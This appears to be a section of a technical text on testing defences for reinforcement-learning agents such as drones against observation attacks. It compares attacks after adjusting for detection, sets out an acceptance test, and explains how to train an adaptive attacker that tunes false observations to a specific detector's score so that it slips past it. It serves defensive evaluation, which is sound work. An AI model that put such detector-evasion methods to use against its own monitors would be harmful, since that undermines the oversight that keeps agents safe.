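The preprint's detector caught an average of 97.5 per cent of SA-MDP attacks at a budget of 0.2, but flagged only 4.2 per cent of episodes under the illusory attack. After adjusting for detection, the SA-MDP score falls from 87 to about 2 per cent, while the illusory score falls only from 67 to about 64. By this measure, the illusory attack is more dangerous, even though it does less damage before detection is taken into account.

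The calculation assumes that an alarm at any time undoes all the harm. In CartPole, the SA-MDP attack makes the pole fall after about nine steps. An alarm at the eighth step would count as a complete success for the defender, even though the pole could probably no longer be saved. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe their assumption as a middle ground between responses that do nothing and responses that lead to the attacker's prosecution, but it is very optimistic when the harm is a crashed drone.

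A more realistic formula multiplies the detection rate by the share of the harm that the response prevents, s:

adjusted score = attack score × (1 − s × detection rate)

| Harm prevented after an alarm | SA-MDP | Illusory |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 64% |
| 75% | 23% | 65% |
| 50% | 45% | 66% |
| 25% | 66% | 66% |
| 0% | 87% | 67% |

The illusory attack is more damaging only if the response prevents more than about a quarter of the harm. If the response is slow, an attacker has little reason to hide. Neither formula includes a penalty for false alarms, so a detector that flagged every episode would get a perfect score.

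### An acceptance test

An acceptance test should run the detector, the contingency action and the policy together, because each can undermine the others. It can proceed in this order:

1. The designer sets the false-alarm rate on complete recordings without an attack, then leaves the threshold unchanged for the rest of the test.
2. The agent runs in unfamiliar but genuine conditions, such as strong wind, a heavier parcel or a new camera. The designer counts the needless responses and the harm they do.
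3. The designer triggers the contingency action at random moments without an attack.
4. The designer attacks each channel in turn, then several together, and measures the time and damage from the first false observation until the agent is safe.
5. An adaptive attacker, who knows the whole defence, tries to do as much damage as possible.

Dash and colleagues carried out a version of the third step when they evaluated SpecGuard. They deliberately caused false alarms in 500 simulated missions. The recovery policy broke no rules, so the true failure rate in those conditions is probably below 0.6 per cent. The designer should also trigger the action where it would do the most harm, such as over a crowd or during landing.

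In the fourth step, testers have to measure recovery time from the start of the attack. SpecGuard's published recovery times start with the alarm, so they leave out the detection delay. In the DeLorean tests, an undetected GPS attack could last 15 to 18 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 15 metres a second to cover 225 to 270 metres. Testers also have to include episodes without an alarm and all the damage they cause.

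The DeLorean tests also show why the designer should test attacks on single sensors and on combinations. The detector took up to 18 seconds to catch an attack on GPS alone, but less than 3.3 seconds when all the sensors gave false readings. Recovery, however, was harder when more sensors were attacked. PID-Piper succeeded in every mission with one type of sensor attacked, but in only 20 per cent of missions with two.

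#### Building the adaptive attacker

Defences have repeatedly failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), defeated ten detectors of manipulated images. Tramèr and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), defeated 13 defences whose developers had already tried their own adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in 12 defences for language models. Its attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero.

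The training method for illusory attacks offers a starting point for agents with sensors. As in the lava world, the attacker pays a penalty for unrealistic observations, but the weight of the penalty, λ, now changes during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(D − ε))

Here D measures how far the false observations depart from the environment's dynamics, ε is the departure allowed, and α sets how quickly λ changes. The penalty grows when the observations are too unrealistic, and when they are more realistic than necessary it shrinks, allowing the attacker to do more damage. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated D over the last 50 steps, matched ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task and trained each attacker for four million steps.

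A designer can make this attacker stronger by replacing D with the detector's own score. The attacker can then find weaknesses specific to that detector, such as a sensor whose errors hardly affect the score. The attacker's reward should also include any harm the contingency action does, so that it can learn to cause alarms when they would help it.

A badly trained attacker can make a weak defence look strong, so the designer should first switch the detector off and confirm that the attacker does at least as much damage as the standard SA-MDP attack. It also helps to train the attacker from several starting points and report the defence's worst result, since a real attacker would use the best attack found.

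The number of test runs limits what the designer can conclude. If 59 attacked flights in a row end without unacceptable damage, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that this attacker succeeds in fewer than 5 per cent of flights under the same conditions. The 5 per cent limit doesn't apply to an attacker who finds a different method.
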